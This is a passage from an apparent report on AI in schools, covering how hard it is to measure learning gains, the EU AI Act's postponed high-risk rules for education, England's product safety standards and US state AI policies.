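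Measuring learning is much harder. With two classes of 30, a school will probably detect a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The gain in Asher's experiment was 0.24, and detecting an effect that small would take roughly 270 students in each group. Schools could pool their results, but one school's comparison of test scores will mostly reflect chance. The school's error counts are more useful, and it should repeat them when the supplier changes the model.

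### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats some AI systems used in education as high-risk, including those that evaluate learning outcomes, decide admissions or monitor tests for cheating. Providers must make high-risk systems appropriately accurate and state the level of accuracy in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum percentage. People must be able to oversee these systems and override their output, and the oversight rules specifically mention the tendency to rely on a machine too much.

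These obligations don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the start date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms the new date. The Act's rules on AI literacy already apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

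Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in education is high-risk. Software that marks assessed work is likely to be. A general chatbot that explains homework may not be, but a tutor that evaluates students to steer their learning could be. Schools should ask suppliers how they have classified a product.

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for England. The department wrote them for developers and suppliers, but suggests that schools may also find them useful when choosing products. The January 2026 update added cognitive development to a list that already covered areas such as filtering and privacy. The list has headings for design and testing, governance, and monitoring and reporting, but none for accuracy. In the department's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI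 Safety Summit*, the minister said the updated standards "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development". This deals more directly with the harm of AI giving students answers than with the harm of those answers being wrong.

In the United States, the rules depend on the state. By August 2026, 37 states had published official AI guidance that schools could use as a blueprint, according to Gecker and Bynum. South Carolina had not, so Charleston's school district wrote its own policy. Utah law requires every district to have an AI policy by July 2027.
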